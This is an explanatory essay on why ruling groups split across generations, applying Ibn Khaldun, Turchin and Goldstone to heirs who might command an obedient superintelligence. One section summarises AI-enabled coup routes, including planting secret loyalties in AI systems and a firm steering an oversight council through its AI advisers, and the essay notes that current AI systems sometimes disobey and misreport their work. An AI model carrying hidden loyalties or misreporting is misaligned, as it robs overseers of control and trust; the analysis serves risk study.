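# Generational loss of cohesion and elite overproduction in ruling groups

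## Founders, heirs and the command of a superintelligence

A ruling group is the set of people who jointly hold supreme power, whether they are a family, a tribe, a party or a committee. Some ruling groups fall to invaders or popular revolts, while others split from within. There are two well-known explanations for these splits. Ibn Khaldun, a fourteenth-century North African historian, held that the solidarity that wins a group power fades over three or four generations of rule. The sociologist Jack Goldstone and Peter Turchin, a scientist who builds mathematical models of history, hold that people with a claim to high position multiply faster than the positions do, and that some of those who miss out turn on those in power. This surplus is usually called elite overproduction. A rival view is that whether a group splits depends mainly on its rules for handing on power and the institutions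 behind those rules. A fourth view is that a superintelligence would end this cycle of winning and losing power, because whoever commanded it could fix their regime in place for a very long time, an outcome known as lock-in.

Suppose a few people, the founding commanders, come to command an AI that is far more capable than any human and does what they tell it. When they die or retire, other people take over, some by descent (heirs) and some by appointment or election (successors). This case has no precedent, and the four views give different answers about whether the newcomers would hold together or split into factions competing for access to the AI.

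### The terms, in a family firm

Three sisters start a chain of bakeries. They borrow the money and work the night shifts together, and each would let the other two sign for her. The sisters are the firm's ruling group, and their cohesion is their readiness to act as one, share the proceeds and accept losing an argument. Ibn Khaldun called the political version asabiyyah, which his translator Franz Rosenthal renders as "group feeling".

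Thirty years later, eight cousins own the shares, but the firm still has only one managing director. The eldest sister's three children agree before every meeting how they will vote, which makes them a faction, a part of the ruling group that acts together against other parts of it. The firm's elite includes everyone with an unusually large share of power there, so the regional managers belong to it as well as the cousins. One cousin took a business degree on the understanding that she would become managing director. She is an elite aspirant, a person who seeks a position of power that may not be available and thinks she is entitled to it. If the others pass her over and she teams up with a competitor to force a sale, she has joined a counter-elite. The succession rule determines who takes over when the managing director leaves, and it could be seniority, a shareholders' vote, the outgoing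 director's choice, or an unwritten custom.

The firm can also go wrong in ways that have little to do with cohesion. The cousins may be bad at running bakeries, or a capable accountant may end up making all the decisions while the family signs the papers. Dynasties have also lost their skill or been taken over by their servants, but those are separate questions from division within the group, which is the subject here. An AI that stopped obeying would be like the accountant, so the case assumes that the AI obeys. This is a large assumption, since today's AI systems sometimes disobey instructions and misreport their own work.

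### How a few people could come to be in command

Rulers, even dictators, have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse an order. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this dependence in three ways.

One route is what the report calls singular loyalty, in which leaders replace people with AI systems that obey only those leaders. A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, and so has a respectable reason to ask that military robots obey him. If the builders train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but never settle which takes priority, the robots may carry out an illegal order. Another route is secret loyalty. A chief executive could tell the company's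 AI workforce to give the next generation of systems a hidden allegiance, which those systems pass on to their successors until eventually an army buys them. The last route is exclusive access. Rising costs, secrecy and the automation of research all reduce the number of people who can use the strongest systems, until perhaps one person has millions of them working on strategy, weapons and hacking. Each route makes the others easier, since someone with exclusive access to the best systems can plant loyalties that nobody else can detect. The plotters would not need to automate a whole army, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the rest of the army stayed out of it.

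The more recent case for worry rests on speed. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), a large group that includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, consider what happens once AI does the work of improving AI. They calculate that when such systems match human experts at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas leading companies now employ thousands. Whether progress then accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Based on the limited data available, they think it could speed up tenfold within about a year and a half if no other bottleneck appeared. This matters politically because, they argue, checks on power hold only while no actor can vastly out-think and out-execute the others. They add that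 in the longer run, automating the main functions of the state could reduce the human cooperation that anyone needs to seize or consolidate power.

If AI progress accelerated fast enough, the first project to build human-level AI would decide what happens next to the world. It might share that power out again, but Forethought's *AGI and World Government* points out that this would be the project's own choice. The founding commanders of such a world could have gained their position without plotting, just by being in charge at the time.

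These arguments are about mechanisms, since nobody has yet carried out such a coup, and there are decent reasons to think that power might stay spread out. Chan and colleagues note that AI may become superhuman in narrow fields long before it does so generally, and may diffuse to rivals in time to preserve some checks. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that the acceleration might fizzle out and let the laggards catch up, or that cheaper methods might put equally strong AI in many hands. The question about heirs arises only if none of these things keeps power spread out, and it tends to be neglected when attention goes to keeping the machine under control. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, asks who would control those who control the AI. If nobody outside the group can, any remaining restraint has to come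 from its other members.

### Who gives the orders

Four forms of command are worth keeping apart, because they would split in different places.

If the superintelligence obeys one ruler, there is no committee to split into factions. Instead, the ruler's children, ministers and favourites, who do not yet command it, quarrel over the succession.

A voting committee can divide while all its members are still in office. A few members can also gain control of it while the others keep their votes. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, the US government puts all American AI development under a nine-seat Oversight Council. A company called Apex holds only three of the seats, but it also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. Within a few years, the executives of Apex and a partner firm are steering every major decision by controlling what the other members read.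 They could seize the council outright but see no need to. A formal vote on what a superintelligence is ordered to do may therefore be worth little to a member who depends on a colleague's AI for information.

A family that passes command down by birth keeps producing heirs after every position is filled. If three founders have three children each, their descendants all do the same, and no cousins marry, the founders will have nine children, twenty-seven grandchildren and eighty-one great-grandchildren. A family can restrict who inherits, but then a growing number of excluded relatives would have reason to dislike the succession rule.

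A self-renewing board chooses its own new members, so its size can stay the same. The AI company Anthropic has such a body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to look after the public's interest in what the company does. Anthropic describes it as an independent body of five trustees that can elect and remove some of the company's directors. Existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company, and Anthropic says the trustees have no financial stake in it.

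Real arrangements mix the forms, and the mixture can change when the founders leave. Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public is an example. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story, the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote on certain matters, while the trust controls a majority of the board seats. Once most of the founders have left and their special stock is gone, the board divides into three groups of similar size whose members serve three-year terms. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the same document as letting the founders largely run the company indefinitely, able to overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and as giving the trust control once enough founders depart. The founders and their successors would thus govern under different rules, both set in advance.

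*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the company's board as it stood before the share sale, with seven seats, one of them vacant, and a chief executive who broke ties. The six sitting directors could split three to three, in which case the chief executive, who was one of the six, would decide. Nobody at Anthropic commands a superintelligence, but people who did would need similar rules, and someone would have to hold the deciding vote.

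### Two meanings of "generation"

The three-or-four-generation claim is about family descent, in which each generation lasts decades. On a board, a generation can only mean a cohort of appointees, which may last no longer than a term of office. If every member of a board left after a single three-year term, the fourth cohort would be in place within a decade, whereas a family takes about a century to reach its great-grandchildren. Anyone who says that the founders' solidarity will last "four generations" has to specify whether they mean generations of a family or cohorts of appointees.

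Heirs and appointees also differ in how they arrive. Heirs grow up around power and get it because of who their parents were, without anyone selecting them. Appointees come in as adults, and existing members can select them for ability or for agreeing with the group. Neither heirs nor appointees were there at the start, so they did not share the founders' risks and know only secondhand about any trust those risks created. If cohesion comes from shared danger, it should decline under both. If it comes from upbringing or careful selection, a family and a board could differ considerably in how well they stay united.

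### What stays scarce when everything else is plentiful

One objection is that heirs would have nothing to fight about. A superintelligence might produce so much that every heir could have a palace, a private laboratory and a thousand copies of the machine to run it. In that sense, access to the machine need not be scarce.

If one commander tells the machine to build something and another tells it to stop, it can obey only one of them. Either a person decides which order it follows or there is a rule for deciding, and somebody has the power to change that rule. Adding computers or copies of the machine does not resolve the conflict, because each copy must also follow one order or the other. Likewise, only one person can be first in the order of command, however rich the people in line are.

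Hirsch (1976), in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of *Social Limits to Growth*, called social distinction, exclusive access and leadership positions "positional goods" and argued that no amount of growth can satisfy the desire for them. Pagano, in *Positional Goods and Asymmetric Development*, formalizes the idea. When one person consumes an amount *x* of a good, another person thereby consumes *t·x* of it. For bread, *t* = 0, because one person's loaf gives the other nothing. For a pure public good, *t* = 1, because the other person gets all of it too. For power, *t* = −1, because one person can dominate only to the extent that another is dominated.

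A good can be public in one relationship and positional in another. Pagano's example is national security, which is a public good among fellow citizens (*t* = 1) and a positional good toward a rival nation (*t* = −1). Command of a superintelligence would be similar. The members of the ruling group would share its protection against outsiders, since a machine that protects one of them can protect them all. Among the members, though, final authority over the machine would be a positional good. A group may therefore look very united while it has an outside opponent and have plenty to quarrel about once it has none.

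Adding seats to a committee does not create more power to share. In a committee of nine with equal votes, each member holds about 11% of the voting power. If the committee doubles in size to make room for disappointed relatives, each member, old or new, holds less than 6%, and still only one member can chair it.

Pagano expects competition for such goods to be harder than competition for ordinary ones, and sometimes more violent. Everyone has a reason to spend effort on getting ahead, much of the effort cancels out, and nobody can safely stop. *Polycentric status contests*, a journal article in the same tradition, suggests that such contests become more prominent as societies grow richer and basic needs are met, so rich societies may be less peaceful than many people assume. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas reports some experimental evidence that people value exclusivity.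 Subjects' willingness to pay for a product roughly doubled when they learned that a random subset of others would be excluded from it. Since the subjects were anonymous, they were not showing off, and seem to have just liked having what others could not. But this finding concerns small purchases, so it is only weak evidence about whether relatives would fight each other for control of the world.

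Conflict among the heirs could be reduced in several ways. They could divide the world into domains and give each heir the final say in one, which would remove most occasions for conflict but leave disputes over the borders and who may redraw them. Some heirs will not want to rule. Many organisations also have a single president and never split over the position. In a golf club, for example, most members who wanted to be captain keep playing after someone else gets the job.

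But the disappointed golfer still has a house that the captain cannot take away, while a commander who loses access to an obedient superintelligence may have nothing to fall back on. Forethought observes that a coup leader with loyal AI could afterwards replace every human supporter, including the closest allies. The same holds for any member of a ruling group who gains sole command, however they get it. The others would keep their property only as long as that person allowed it, so even an heir with no ambition might want command, simply to keep it from a cousin.

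## Ibn Khaldun's claim that solidarity lasts three or four generations

Ibn Khaldun (1332–1406) set out his theory of why ruling houses rise and fall in *The Muqaddimah*, the introduction to his history of the world. He knew such houses firsthand. His family had served the Hafsids, the dynasty that ruled Tunis, for about a century when the ruler of Fez took the city in 1347. The ruler withdrew the following year, and Ibn Khaldun later held office at several courts. Franz Rosenthal, who translated the book into English, writes in an introduction reposted on a blog in 2009 as *Muqaddimah Ibn Khaldun* that Ibn Khaldun treated rulers as employers and felt no deeper tie to any of them.

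### Where solidarity comes from and how it wins power

Ibn Khaldun assumes that most people will take their neighbour's property unless something stops them. In a town the government stops them, though nothing stops the ruler from doing the same. The desert has no government, so a camp depends on elders whom everyone respects and on young men who will fight for it. They fight well only if they care what happens to one another. A man with no relatives beside him slips away when the battle looks dangerous, because he expects nobody to help him. Men who have relatives with them stay because of asabiyyah, which Ibn Khaldun explains as affection and a willingness to fight and die for each other.

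Ibn Khaldun thought solidarity usually comes from kinship, since people feel shame when someone humiliates a relative. But he thought long familiarity, growing up together, and facing death together create the bond, rather than blood itself. A pedigree, he wrote, is "something imaginary and devoid of reality", and it helps only if it brings people into close contact. A common ancestor whom only genealogists remember inspires no solidarity. Clients (dependants who live under a family's protection) can come to share that family's solidarity, and so can a fugitive whom another tribe takes in.

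The strength of the bond between followers and a ruling family also depends on when the followers joined. Those who joined before the family won power are almost relatives, and after a while most people assume that they are. Those who join afterwards are outranked by their patron from the start, and everyone remembers when they arrived, so their bond is weaker. By this reasoning, people appointed by a ruling group after its victory would be less attached to it than the founders were to each other, even if none of the appointees had inherited anything.

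Hardship strengthens these ties. Desert families cannot survive without each other, and few outsiders want to join them, so their groups stay close and distinct. Desert life also makes them brave. Ibn Khaldun compares them to wild gazelles and donkeys, which lose their vigour once people tame and feed them.

A tribe contains many families, each with its own loyalties, and Ibn Khaldun thinks it will split unless one family's following is stronger than all the others combined. A chief whom people obey out of respect has leadership, while one who can force them to obey has what Ibn Khaldun calls royal authority. A chief will take royal authority if he gets the chance, because it is very pleasant to have. The united tribe then attacks its neighbours. Each group it defeats and absorbs makes it stronger and more ambitious, until it is as strong as the ruling dynasty. If that dynasty has decayed,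 the tribe replaces it. If the dynasty is still strong, it may take the tribe into its service, as the Abbasid caliphs of Baghdad did with the Turks.

Religion can add to this strength by making people less jealous of each other. By Ibn Khaldun's figures, about 30,000 Muslims beat 120,000 Persians at the battle of al-Qadisiyyah. But he did not think religion could replace solidarity. He mentions a preacher in the Moroccan mountains who gathered a following and seized a town, but died within forty days of starting his mission.

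### Counting the generations

Ibn Khaldun counts generations twice, and gets four the first time and three the second.

The count of four applies to a "house", a family that can point to a line of distinguished ancestors. The builder of its reputation knows how much work it took and keeps up the qualities that made it possible. His son learned those qualities from him in person, but has a weaker grasp of them because he never needed them himself. The grandson has only tradition to go on, so he imitates. The great-grandson thinks the reputation never took any work. He has seen people treat his family with respect all his life and attributes this to his birth. He therefore keeps away from the relatives and followers on whom his position depends, and shows them none of the humility that earned their obedience. They come to despise him and give the leadership to another branch of the family.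 Ibn Khaldun allows that a house may collapse sooner, or last into a fifth or sixth generation in a state of decline.

Ibn Khaldun's count of three generations applies to dynasties, and he takes a generation to be forty years. In his account, the first generation is poor and tough, and its members share the glory. The second has moved from the desert to the city, where one man claims the glory and the rest get used to obeying him. But its members knew the founders, and they hope the old days will return or imagine they never ended. The third has completely forgotten the desert and lost its solidarity, so the ruler has to bring in outsiders to defend it.

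| Generation | In a house | In a dynasty | Years since the founding |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The builder | Shares hardship and glory | 0–40 |
| Second | The son who knew him | Obeys one man but remembers the founders | 40–80 |
| Third | The imitator | Has lost its solidarity and needs defenders | 80–120 |
| Fourth | The destroyer | Loses what is left of the family's prestige | After 120 |

Ibn Khaldun himself reconciles the counts of three and four generations. He says the dynasty wears out over three generations, so the fourth loses the family's prestige. Prestige is lost later because outsiders cannot see solidarity directly. The third generation still rides well and wears the right clothes, which fools people until someone makes a demand that this generation cannot resist.

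The two accounts are not fully consistent. When the fourth-generation heir of a house falls, his relatives still have enough solidarity to agree on a replacement, but in the dynasty solidarity has disappeared by the third generation. A chapter on how power passes between branches of a people helps explain the difference. After a conquest, only a few of the victors can have places near the throne, because there is "not enough room for all to compete". (The theory of elite overproduction starts from a similar shortage.) The rest do not share in the luxury, so they keep their solidarity and take over when the ruling branch is worn out. A people can go through several ruling branches in this way before it loses power to outsiders. The limit of three or four generations therefore applies to those who enjoy power, and their poorer relatives may still be united.

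### How holding power uses up solidarity

The first cause of decay is that one man claims all the glory. Ibn Khaldun attributes this partly to pride, which he thinks is innate, and partly to the needs of government, since several people with equal control might disagree and ruin everything. While the glory belonged to the whole group, its members would sooner die than lose it. Once the ruler has taken it, along with much of their property, they have much less reason to risk their lives. Their children grow up thinking of their allowances as pay for military service, and few people will agree to die for pay. Ibn Khaldun regards the ruler's takeover as unavoidable, though whether it happens under the first, second or third ruler depends on how hard the other families resist.

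Luxury is the second cause. Each generation wants to live better than the last, so the ruler has to raise allowances, but tax revenue is roughly fixed. Suppose it pays for 10,000 soldiers and the cost of each soldier rises by half. The ruler can now afford about 6,700, and after another such rise about 4,400. Ibn Khaldun says that the army shrinks in this way three or four times, until it is as small as it can be and the neighbours notice its weakness. In a later passage, which the Schumacher Center for a New Economics reprints, he names soldiers and money as the two foundations of royal authority and says that decay affects both.

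The third cause is ease. People who have won power stop doing the tiresome things they did to get it and start building palaces and planting gardens. Their children grow up knowing only this life, and soon only their fighting skills and emblems distinguish them from other townspeople.

Of the three causes, only the ruler's monopoly of glory directly concerns cohesion. Luxury and ease would weaken even a fully loyal army of kinsmen, because they make soldiers fewer and softer. That might matter little to a ruling group guarded by machines.

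Ibn Khaldun also divides a dynasty's life into five stages according to how the ruler behaves. In the first stage he wins power and keeps nothing for himself alone. In the second he shuts out the relatives who helped him win it, since they have as good a claim to rule as he does. This is hard because he is fighting his own kin with the support of a few strangers, whereas the founders had all their kin behind them when they fought strangers. In the third, a comfortable stage, he collects taxes, puts up monuments and pays his soldiers every month. In the fourth he copies his predecessors in everything and is afraid to change anything. In the fifth he spends the treasury on his pleasures, gives the great offices to unsuitable friends, and turns his predecessors' followers against him.

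By this scheme, the ruling group breaks up in the second stage, before the dynasty's best years. A ruler can apparently defeat his own relatives and then have a long and splendid reign. But elsewhere Ibn Khaldun describes this breakup as a chronic disease from which the dynasty cannot recover.

The ruler's reliance on strangers connects the early split to the later collapse. He needs friends who have no claim to the throne, so he appoints strangers as his viziers, generals and tax collectors. His relatives, who used to hold these positions, hate him for this and wait for his fortunes to decline. The Abbasids at first employed prominent Arabs but later gave the office of vizier to non-Arabs such as the Barmecides, a family of Persian origin, so power passed to people who had not won it.

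The new men may end up controlling the ruler. If the heir is a child or weak, a vizier governs in his name and brings him up to believe that a king's job is to sit on the throne and shake hands. The vizier avoids taking the royal title because the ruler's people would resent it and destroy him. In Ibn Khaldun's account, an earlier split in the ruling group makes this takeover by servants possible.

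### Why some dynasties outlast their solidarity

Short versions of the theory tend to omit Ibn Khaldun's qualifications, including his view that luxury strengthens a dynasty at first, because prosperous people have many children and attract many followers. He puts the Arabs at about 150,000 in the time of the Prophet and the early caliphs. Two centuries later, the caliph al-Mu'tasim is supposed to have besieged the Byzantine city of Amorium with 900,000 men, a figure that Ibn Khaldun accepts but that is surely far too high. In another chapter, he says that the Arabs' solidarity had been destroyed by the time of al-Mu'tasim's reign. If he is right on both points, the dynasty had its largest army after losing the solidarity that created it. The size of a ruling group's following would then be a poor guide to its unity. He adds that followers cannot sustain a dynasty once its founding family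 has failed.

Ibn Khaldun also thinks that fresh recruits can restore a dynasty. The Turkish rulers of Egypt bought white slaves, the Mamluks, who made hardier and keener soldiers than the sons of earlier slaves because those sons had grown up as a ruling class. The Hafsids, the Almohad rulers of Tunisia whom his own family served, often recruited from Arab and Berber tribes instead of from their own people, who had grown used to luxury. This gave the dynasty "another, new life, unaffected by senility". The first Hafsid ruler came to power in 1228, and the ruler of Fez conquered Tunis 119 years later, almost exactly when Ibn Khaldun's theory predicts. But the Hafsids came back, and Rosenthal dates the start of another flourishing period to 1370. Ibn Khaldun can explain the recovery by the recruits, although he calls such a cure temporary.

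Ibn Khaldun mentions, almost in passing, that a decayed dynasty can survive because nobody attacks it. This changes the theory a great deal, since it means that losing solidarity makes a dynasty unable to resist a challenger but does not produce one. He thought a government could rule with little solidarity in a country without tribes, such as the Egypt of his day, because there was hardly anyone to rebel. Whether a ruling group with an obedient superintelligence would be in the same position is a question for later.

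Habit protects old dynasties as well. People resist a new government because it is strange to them, but after a family has ruled for many generations they obey it as they would a revealed book, and will even fight for it. The Abbasids took the caliphate in 750, and by Ibn Khaldun's account the solidarity behind them had gone by the 840s. Yet the family kept the caliphate for another four centuries, until the Mongols killed the caliph in Baghdad in 1258. For much of that time, other people controlled the caliphs and most of the provinces.

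### What the argument rests on

Ibn Khaldun's figure of 120 years for the life of a dynasty rests on very little evidence. He reports that physicians and astrologers give human beings a natural lifespan of 120 years, the length of what astrologers called the great lunar year, though he says in the same passage that Muslims live to between sixty and seventy. He then sets a generation equal to the average length of a life, which he gives as forty years, and multiplies by three to get 120, so a dynasty appears to last exactly as long as a person's natural lifespan.

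The forty years come from scripture. God kept the Israelites in the desert for forty years, on his reading, so that the generation that had known slavery in Egypt would die out and a braver one could replace it. In one chapter forty years is the shortest time in which this can happen, and in another it is the average. Either way, the time that adults take to die off is different from the time between a father's birth and his son's, and a line of descent runs on the second of these. Rosenthal mentions that Ibn Khaldun also had a rule of three generations to a century, which would make each one about thirty-three years and bring the dynasty's lifespan down to a hundred. (His own family tree was no help. It had ten generations in seven hundred years, and Rosenthal concludes that some were missing.)

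Ibn Khaldun again cites scripture to support his claim that a house lasts four generations. He refers to Muhammad's description of Joseph as the noble son of a noble father, grandfather and great-grandfather, and to the Torah's statement that God punishes the sins of fathers down to the third and fourth generations. Neither text is about how long families stay powerful. He lists peoples and dynasties that rose and fell, but does not count how many lasted three generations and how many lasted six.

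A more serious difficulty is that Ibn Khaldun seldom measures solidarity separately from its results. He infers that a tribe was united because it won, or that a dynasty had lost its unity because it fell. If a dynasty survives, he attributes this to its many supporters, its recruitment of new ones, or its luck with its neighbours. Each explanation is reasonable enough, but together they can fit almost any history. Testing the theory would require a sign of cohesion that can be observed before the outcome is known, such as how often relatives fought each other over the throne.

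The decline could also be regression to the mean. A band that conquers a kingdom is the most successful of many that tried, and was probably unusually united, able and lucky. Its children would probably be closer to average in all three even if they had grown up in the same hardship. To support Ibn Khaldun's theory, the evidence would have to show that the decline continues from the second generation to the third and is worse in families that live in greater luxury.

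His setting limits the theory too. Shalizi (2025), in the notebook entry *ibn Khaldûn*, points out that Ibn Khaldun ignored differences in military technology, and suspects that there were no important ones in the world Ibn Khaldun could observe. When all sides have much the same weapons, the more cohesive side has a large advantage. An army with better weapons could win with less solidarity, so power would depend less on cohesion.

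Ibn Khaldun's idea that each generation understands less well than the last why its members need each other still seems plausible, for appointees as well as for heirs. But it doesn't explain why solidarity should last three or four generations instead of two or ten.

### Turchin's frontier model

Peter Turchin turned part of this theory into a mathematical model in his book *Historical Dynamics* (2003). Paul Smaldino, who published a *Replica of Turchin's (2003) Metaethnic Frontier model* in the Computational Model Library in 2026, describes the model as essentially a formalization of Ibn Khaldun. The one large difference is that solidarity in Turchin's model fades with distance from an enemy, rather than with time in power as Ibn Khaldun claimed.

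Turchin defines asabiyyah as a society's capacity for collective action. According to *Implementing Turchin's Metaethnic Frontier Theory With NetLogo* (2019), a programmer's account of rebuilding the model, he thinks conflict with other groups raises asabiyyah in a small group and a population too large for its resources lowers it. Small groups that differ only a little will also band together against people who differ from them a lot, for instance in religion. A border between two such different peoples is a metaethnic frontier, where Turchin expects new empires to start. Arnold Kling, writing at Econlib, gives the Muscovites and the American settlers as examples.

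The simplest version treats a whole state as one unit, with a size and a level of solidarity. Cheon and Poghosyan (2015), in *Spiral orbits and oscillations in historical evolution of empires*, print it as two equations:

d*A*/d*t* = *c* *S* *A* (1 − *A*/*h*) − *a*

d*S*/d*t* = *r* (1 − *A*/(2*b*)) *S* (1 − *S*)

Here *t* is time, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which *A* and *S* change. *A* is the size of the state, which can be measured by its population, territory or economic output. *S* is its solidarity, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The constant *h* is the largest size that the land's resources allow, and *c* sets how fast the state grows. The constant *a* is a steady loss that growth must offset, which one can think of as pressure from hostile neighbours. In the second equation, *r* sets how fast solidarity changes, and solidarity stops rising and starts to fall once the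 state's size passes 2*b*.

The 2 can be explained by averaging. Suppose solidarity grows fastest at the frontier, more slowly further inland, and not at all at a distance *b*, beyond which it shrinks. In a territory that stretches a distance *A* inland, the average growth is *r*(1 − *A*/(2*b*)). A small state becomes more united because nearly all of it is frontier, while a large one becomes less united because most of it is interior.

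A small, united state therefore grows, and at first its solidarity rises too. Once its size passes 2*b*, solidarity starts to fall, but enough remains to keep the state growing. Eventually there is too little to offset the loss *a*, and the state shrinks. With *c* = 1, *h* = 1 and *a* = 0.03, a state of size 0.4 needs a solidarity of 0.125 to maintain its size, and one of size 0.8 needs about 0.19. When the shrinking state falls below 2*b*, its solidarity begins to recover, but usually too late. Cheon and Poghosyan describe the outcome as a single rise and fall, but it depends on the constants. If 2*b* is more than half of *h*, a state that starts near the balance point can settle there permanently.

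Setting *a* to zero in these equations represents Ibn Khaldun's case of a dynasty that nobody attacks. The rate of change in the first equation is then never negative while *A* is below *h*, so a state that had lost all its solidarity would stop growing but never shrink.

Cheon and Poghosyan suspect that a state left to itself can rise more than once. They add a third variable to the equations for the state's religion, science and art, which builds up after solidarity does and can let the state rise a second time or last indefinitely. They have ancient Egypt and Byzantium in mind but do not fit the equations to data from either, so this shows only that such a history is mathematically possible.

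Turchin also built a version with a map. Alex Mesoudi reconstructs it in a programming tutorial, *Model 12*, as a square grid of 21 by 21 regions, each with its own solidarity *S*. In each step, *S* rises by 0.2 × *S* × (1 − *S*) in frontier regions, which border a different empire or unclaimed land, and falls by a tenth in interior regions, which are all the others. If *S* starts at 0.1, it rises to 0.118 in a frontier region and falls to 0.09 in an interior one. Regions then attack their neighbours, and an attack succeeds if the attacker's power exceeds the defender's by a set margin. A region's power is the size of its empire times the empire's average solidarity, reduced by the region's distance from the empire's centre. An empire dissolves if its average solidarity falls below 0.003.

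With Turchin's settings, empires keep rising and falling. As an empire expands, its interior grows and its average solidarity falls, until a more united group on its border invades and repeats the process. When Mesoudi turned off the changes in solidarity, the first empire spread over about 92% of the map and stayed there. When he reduced the handicap of distance, the first empire soon filled the whole map. It then had no frontier, so its solidarity fell everywhere until it dissolved, and no empire replaced it.

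That last result, in which a state without rivals falls apart, follows from the collapse rule. Turchin assumed that an empire with almost no solidarity dissolves even if no one attacks it, whereas Ibn Khaldun said that it may carry on. The grid model can't be used to test which of them is right, because Turchin's assumption is built into it.

The model also does not reproduce Ibn Khaldun's three or four generations. Mesoudi calls each step a generation, and an interior region that loses a tenth of its solidarity in each one still has about two-thirds of it after four. Losing half takes seven generations, and falling from 0.1 to below the level at which an empire dissolves takes 34. A tenth is only Turchin's default value, though, and a higher rate of loss would shorten these times. Mesoudi repeats Turchin's warning that quite different theories could produce equally realistic cycles, which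 is why Turchin went on to test the model against European history.

The model also assumes, with no stated cause, that solidarity fades in the interior. Ibn Khaldun attributed this to glory, luxury and ease. Mesoudi notes that Turchin later attributed it to elite overproduction instead.

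## The claim that too many elites compete for too few positions

The theory of elite overproduction concerns how many people expect a high position and how many such positions exist. If a throne has ten claimants, nine of them will go without it, however brave and loyal they all are. The gap between the two numbers can grow while everyone's character stays the same, so the theory does not require the heirs to be worse than the founders.

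### Goldstone's search for a common cause

In the late 1970s Goldstone was a graduate student at Harvard, trying to understand how governments with armies and large bureaucracies could lose control of their countries. He recalls in *Demographic Structural Theory* (2017) that two features of revolutions puzzled him. In a great revolution, almost every kind of conflict breaks out together, with elites fighting the state and each other, peasants fighting landlords, and workers fighting employers. Revolutions also cluster in time. Europe, the Ottoman Empire and China all had revolutions or large rebellions in the mid-seventeenth century, and another wave came in the decades around 1800. If the conflicts had separate causes, they would coincide only by chance, so Goldstone looked for one slow force that could drive all of them in many countries at once.

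He came to the idea by accident, when he needed a teaching job and the only one left was on a course about American family demography, a subject that had never interested him. There he learned that the baby boom had pushed up demand for housing, university places, jobs and public spending, and he wondered what a longer rise in population would do to a farming economy. He reasoned that more people would eat more of the harvest, leaving less surplus for a growing number of elite families to fight over. Rents and prices would rise and wages would fall. The state would need more money for a bigger army, and everyone would resist paying for it. Meanwhile, high rents and growing towns would make some commoners rich enough to want high office, just when the government could not afford to create more offices.

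The population records fitted Goldstone's theory. In the half-century before every major revolution or rebellion he looked at between 1500 and 1900, the population had grown substantially. In the quieter periods, roughly 1450 to 1550 and 1660 to 1760, it hardly grew. This comparison matters because growth before revolutions would prove little if populations had been growing all the time.

Goldstone's dissertation committee rejected the idea anyway. Theda Skocpol, a leading scholar of revolutions, told him that people are not passive animals who rebel under population pressure. He then proposed studying one case, the English Revolution of 1640, in which class, region and religion do not neatly explain who took which side. Supporters of the king and of Parliament came from the same places and classes, and often from the same families. Goldstone attributes these divisions to competition for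 advancement at every level of the elite. He combined measures of popular distress, elite competition and royal finances into a single number, the Political Stress Indicator, which was low before the seventeenth century, peaked between 1640 and 1660, and then fell.

*Revolution and Rebellion in the Early Modern World* (1991) extended the argument to the French Revolution, the revolutions of 1830 and 1848, the fall of China's Ming dynasty and several Ottoman revolts. The American Sociological Association gave the book its top prize, but most historians rejected it. The historian Lawrence Stone wrote a damning review, although he had pointed out in 1965 that a growing number of elite aspirants helped cause the English Revolution.

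Turchin, who had studied cycles in animal populations, took up what is now called structural-demographic theory in the early 2000s and later used it to forecast unrest in the United States. He also gave elites a more central role in the theory, which in Goldstone's 1991 account had been driven by population growth. *A review essay on End Times* (Goldstone, 2023) describes the main pattern in one of Turchin's later books as elite overproduction together with the impoverishment of ordinary people.

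### Four kinds of elite

*Structural-Demographic Theory*, a summary on Peter Turchin's website, classifies elites mostly by how they gained their position. Established elites inherited their wealth and rank, while new elites worked their way up. Aspirants include people with new money or a degree, as well as the younger sons of established families if they are in danger of dropping out of the elite. Counter-elites are aspirants who have become radicals out of frustration.

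Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* calls the idea of elite overproduction conceptually confused, and the idea does leave much unspecified. Vacancies on a supreme court are easy to count, but a society's positions for people who feel they deserve to be important are much harder to count. The number isn't fixed if disappointed people can create new positions for themselves by founding a company or a church.

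### How cheap labour leads to rivalry

The usual sequence starts when wages lag behind economic growth. Turchin (2013), in the book draft *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of American History*, argues that this happens when there are more workers than jobs, and that employers keep the difference. The existing elites get richer, and some able or lucky commoners find it easier to make a fortune because they can hire cheaply too. New members then join the elite faster than existing ones drop out.

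For a while this suits everyone at the top. But rich people compete by spending, so the income a family needs to count as elite keeps rising. Eventually the number of elites grows faster than the surplus they live on, and the average share falls. A few families may still be doing better than ever while many others fall behind. Competition is worst for government posts, because their number barely grows. The United States has one president, nine Supreme Court justices and a hundred senators, regardless of how many people want those posts.

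Those who miss out can accept a lower position or fight for a higher one. Established elites often respond by restricting entry, as Venice did in 1297 when it began to limit membership of its Great Council to existing families. This protects insiders, but outsiders learn that waiting their turn is useless, and Turchin thinks this pushes them to organize as counter-elites. They can then look for support among commoners who are angry about wages. Impoverished elites also press the state for salaries, which worsens its finances.

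Disorder eventually reduces the surplus of elites, but slowly. The Black Death of 1347–52 killed so many people in Western Europe that the survivors had plenty of land. If population alone mattered, peace should have followed soon afterwards, but Europe had about a century of instability. Turchin argues that the plague relieved the pressure on land long before the surplus of nobles disappeared, which took several generations of civil war and families sinking into the lower ranks. One of the better arguments for treating elites separately from the rest of the population is that it gives a reason for this delay.

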